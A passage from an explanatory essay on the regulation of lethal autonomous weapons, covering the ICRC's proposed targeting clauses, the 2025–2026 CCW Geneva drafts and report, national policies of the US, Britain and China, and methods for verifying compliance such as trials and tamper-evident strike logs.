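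| Ambulance with its cross under netting | Barred, but the weapon may take it for an army truck | Barred, but the weapon may take it for something on the list | Not covered, because the target is a vehicle |
| Civilian truck requisitioned to carry troops | Open to attack unless the list names civilian vehicle models | Barred, even while it carries troops | Not covered |
| Soldier lying wounded in the open | Barred, but the weapon has to recognise that he is out of the fight | Barred if the list covers only objects | Barred, whether or not the weapon notices the wound |

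However a rule is worded, a camera cannot detect a cross hidden under camouflage netting. A list of permitted targets still helps protect ambulances indirectly, because a weapon with only a few profiles of distinctive objects is less likely to mistake an ambulance for one of them. A battle tank looks nothing like an ambulance, but several armies use an ambulance version of the M113, an American armoured personnel carrier, so a list that includes personnel carriers brings back the risk of confusion.

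A permitted list would prevent the weapon from attacking the requisitioned truck, although the truck is a lawful target, unless a person authorised that strike individually. An exclusion list that omits civilian vehicles would allow the attack, but the weapon might still attack the truck after the army that requisitioned it had returned it to its owner.

The two lists also differ in their effect on anything the drafters forget. If nobody thinks of mobile cranes, an exclusion list leaves them open to attack, while a permitted list protects them. Armies will therefore argue harder about what goes on a permitted list. The munition in the running example targets one model of army truck, which is arguably military by nature, but armies sell their old trucks, so a farmer may be driving one.

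The case of the wounded soldier shows that the phrase "military objective by nature" may not exclude people. Additional Protocol I defines military objectives by their nature, location, purpose or use only "in so far as objects are concerned", which implies that people can be military objectives too. A government could argue that enemy soldiers are military by nature and are therefore covered by a list of permitted targets that uses this phrase. A proposal meant to exclude soldiers from advance authorisation should do so in a separate clause.

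### The clauses the ICRC proposed

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a list of permitted targets and a ban on targeting people. CCW stands for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the group refers to the weapons in its drafts as lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

One clause would prohibit states from developing or using any such system that is designed or used so that a person sets it off by being present, coming near or touching it, or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The first part closely follows the 1997 mine ban treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine by what it is designed to do. The ICRC adds the words "or used", which would stop an army from using an anti-vehicle weapon against infantry. The target-profile wording covers systems that use cameras and recognition software,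 which can pick out a person from kilometres away.

Some cases would still need interpretation. A motorcycle is an object, but a profile of a moving motorcycle normally includes its rider, so the clause would probably cover it. A profile of a tank does not represent its crew, although an attack on the tank could kill them.

The other clause would require "that the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature", because such objects are unlikely to become protected before the strike.

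The ICRC bases the ban on targeting people mainly on its argument that a person's status changes too quickly. It also argues that anti-personnel systems could be used outside battle. Police might adopt them once armies had them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. These are reasons to stop states from developing such weapons at all, since a rule on battlefield use would not stop police from using them. The ICRC supports these predictions with experience of other weapons.

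According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants states to ban any autonomous weapon that is built to target people or does so in practice. He would also ban a system if people cannot adequately understand, predict or control its effects.

The main drawback of such a ban is that it also prohibits lawful strikes. An army facing infantry in a trench, with no civilians for miles, could not use munitions that select the soldiers as targets without human input. It could still attack them with weapons aimed by a person, provided the radio link or the range allowed it.

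### How the wording changed in Geneva

The expert group worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said states should limit an autonomous weapon to "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to "military objects".

The treaty term is "military objectives", not "military objects". If the drafters meant the treaty term, the clause added nothing to the law and left the requisitioned truck open to attack while it carried troops. If they meant objects that are military in themselves, the clause protected the truck. The ICRC takes the second, narrower reading, since it cites the clause as an earlier form of the restriction it wants restored. The clause also did not require the area inside the perimeter to be free of civilians.

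The same draft also named limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements as ways to control a weapon's effects. A limit on engagements would have applied to the fifty munitions in the casualty example, although it would restrict the number of strikes rather than the number of people harmed. The GGE on LAWS also wanted to stop a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission. That would address Sari's worry about a weapon that adjusts its own confidence threshold.

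The draft's outright prohibitions mostly repeated existing law. The draft barred states from attacking civilians with autonomous weapons and from using any autonomous weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and limit. It did not forbid autonomous attacks on soldiers.

On 7 July 2026 the chair circulated a draft final report. According to the ICRC, the draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature and still did not ban targeting people. The ICRC nevertheless called it a strong enough basis for negotiations and urged states to preserve it.

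Human Rights Watch made the same choice. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it argued that the prohibitions should extend to systems that target people but that this could wait for negotiations. It wanted to save what remained in the draft, including the limits on target type, time, space and number of engagements. This was sensible with four days left and a consensus rule, but it meant that two of the best-known supporters of a ban were not making it a condition of agreement.

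On 3 September the chair nevertheless removed another paragraph, which in the December version had told states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to deal with transfers.

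On the last afternoon, the chair announced that delegates would "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. This is probably why he dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

### The report of 4 September 2026

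Paragraph 25 of the adopted report (document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, listed by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2026) defines the weapons. The chair recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, so what a system was designed to do makes no difference. An army could not exclude a weapon that is capable of killing by saying that it was built only to destroy equipment.

The report also affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch also says the scope narrowed from international law in general to international humanitarian law, which leaves out the human rights law that governs policing.

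The loss of "reliability" matters most for confidence thresholds. As the ICRC described it, the July draft required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The draft set no figure for "adequately", but the word would have given other governments grounds to ask what error rate an army considered adequate. Some delegations had objected that such terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. They were right, but negotiators could have defined the terms.

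Human Rights Watch's account of the adopted text includes neither of the ICRC's clauses. By that account, the ambulance, the truck and the wounded soldier keep the protection existing law gives them, but the text adds no new rule about autonomous weapons to protect them.

Before the adoption, Türkiye said it interpreted paragraph 36(d), on human control, as still letting a weapon act by itself within limits that a person approved beforehand, according to the United Nations transcript. It rejected any reading that would require constant direct human control. On this view, an advance authorisation can be the human control that the report calls for. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that wherever the text uses "must", it only restates obligations that a state already has.

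### The review conference and the dispute over a treaty

The experts recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus on future work. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. It ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the convention's 128 parties will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

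Reports differ over who was responsible for the lack of a treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition, whereas Stanciuc says Russia blocked formal negotiations. The headline of ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) includes the phrase "no firm commitment to rein them in". The group's previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and states have still not settled what that nature should be.

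The United States holds that existing law is sufficient, and Edwards reported as the conference opened that it was expected to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. The American case is strong on the content of the law, since attacking an ambulance or an unconscious soldier is already illegal. It is weaker on timing, because existing law does not settle whether a commander must finish the legal assessment when the weapon is activated. Sari and the ICRC disagree on this point, and each army can adopt the answer that suits it.

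Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that worries humanitarian lawyers. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance, but said that states should choose their own forms of control. If they do, other states will have no common standard for judging a strike.

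Austria, which wants a binding treaty, argued almost the opposite at the same meeting. It warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the open questions. Britain and China took positions in between. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support, and China wanted one that all parties could accept.

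Many states support a treaty, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single party's objection can block one. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 66 CCW parties in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By early September the count was 70 of the 128 parties, or 55%, plus six states outside the convention. The coalition also counts 130 countries that support some kind of binding instrument, and its director told Edwards that only about a dozen oppose one.

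Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) after failing to agree on a full ban within it. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could include the ICRC's clauses in full, but it might not bind the armies furthest ahead with the technology. Russia calls discussion anywhere but the CCW counterproductive.

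The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons do not bind states. Resolution 80/57 reaffirms that a weapon which cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law "must not be used". Even states that oppose a treaty could accept that sentence, because it leaves them to decide which weapons it covers.

### What national policies require

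The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the most detailed published national policy. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt, and for weapons that complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended.

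Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before forces receive them. The directive exempts some types from this review, including supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles and other equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive does not require a person to approve each target. It does not ban autonomous attacks on people, but a weapon designed for such attacks would not be exempt from the senior review. It protects ambulances and wounded soldiers only through its general instruction to follow the law of war. It also does not require designers to load a no-strike list into the weapon. American commanders must still respect that list under other instructions, which were written for strikes planned by people.

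The Pentagon's testing rules require contractors to supply reliable weapons. Yet Human Rights Watch names the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the Geneva text, which then lost the word "reliability". If the American delegation was behind that particular cut, it was presumably objecting to an international commitment rather than to testing for reliability.

Britain's policy, set out in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, people may supervise the weapon in real time or control it through limits they set beforehand. Britain therefore accepts advance authorisation in principle, as Türkiye does.

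In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics: they are lethal, work without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and keep learning beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want. The munition in the running example would be acceptable because it attacks only one model of truck and so does not kill regardless of target.

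| Question | United States (2023) | Britain (2022) | China (2022 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each target? | No | No | No |
| May an autonomous weapon target soldiers? | Yes, after senior review | The policy sets no specific ban | Yes, unless it has the other characteristics |
| Minimum confidence score | None | None | None |
| List of excluded classes | None | None | None |

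The December 2025 draft and the ICRC's clauses set no minimum confidence score either. Governments have good reasons to avoid one. A score of 0.95 can correspond to a 28% probability when targets are rare, so a number in a treaty would mean little without the test conditions behind it. An enemy who knew the number could also work out how good a disguise needs to be. Neither reason applies to a list of excluded classes. The law already protects hospitals and medics openly, so an army would reveal nothing by announcing that its weapons may never attack them autonomously.

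### How anyone could check compliance

Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review every new weapon and determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The December draft called for a further review whenever a change significantly affected how a weapon identifies or engages targets. This matters for software because an update can quickly change how a weapon behaves. But each government reviews its own weapons, and the draft made any exchange of review practices voluntary.

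A reviewer needs different evidence for each of the three ways of writing the limit. For a permitted list, the reviewer can check whether the weapon's target library contains anything other than the permitted targets, such as tanks and radars. For an exclusion list, an entry for "ambulances" doesn't show that the weapon can recognise them, so the reviewer needs test results on how many it fails to recognise at night, in rain or under netting.

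Inspecting the recognition software for profiles that represent people would not be enough to verify a ban on targeting people. A weapon that attacks vehicles may need to recognise people in order to avoid them, and the same software could attack them if somebody changed the mission file. A reviewer would also have to examine the part of the system that decides what to do with each class the software recognises, and confirm that troops in the field could not change it.

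Foreign governments would learn more from tests than from assurances. Outsiders could bring their own vehicles to a trial, including an ambulance with a muddy cross, and record what the weapon did without seeing its code. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Outsiders would also learn how to fool the weapon, so an army would be reluctant to invite a likely opponent. A neutral body could run the trials and publish only the error rates, if governments trusted it to keep the rest secret. A few dozen trials could expose a serious weakness with ambulances, but confirming an error rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000.

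After a strike, the best evidence is the weapon's log. Here is an invented one for the truck half hidden by branches:

```
13:40:05  activated: target file 7, no-strike list of 12:00, minimum score 0.95
14:21:30  truck detected, score 0.82, referred
14:23:10  operator 14 approves the strike
14:23:31  impact
```

The approval came after the detection, so this was an individual authorisation. If the third line were missing, an investigator would know that the weapon had struck below its minimum score without permission. An observer on the ground could not tell the two strikes apart. The log also records the age of the no-strike list, which would help explain why a weapon had hit a clinic that opened at one o'clock.

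*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a way to detect whether an army has altered its logs. For each engagement, the army would keep a sealed record and compute from it a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record. It would give outsiders only the code, which reveals nothing about the operation. If an investigation followed, the army would open the record and anyone could check that it still matched the code.

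This shows that nobody has changed the record since the army handed over the code, but not that the record was accurate or that the army made one for every strike. Serial numbers on munitions would help, because investigators who found a numbered fragment could ask for the matching record. A loitering munition destroys its memory on impact, so it has to transmit its record before it dives. If the enemy is jamming the link, the record may end minutes before the strike.

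The December draft would have required states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents. By 3 September the chair had cut that paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", as he put it. The CCW has no inspectors, so the state that carried out a strike would usually decide whether anyone else saw the log of that strike.
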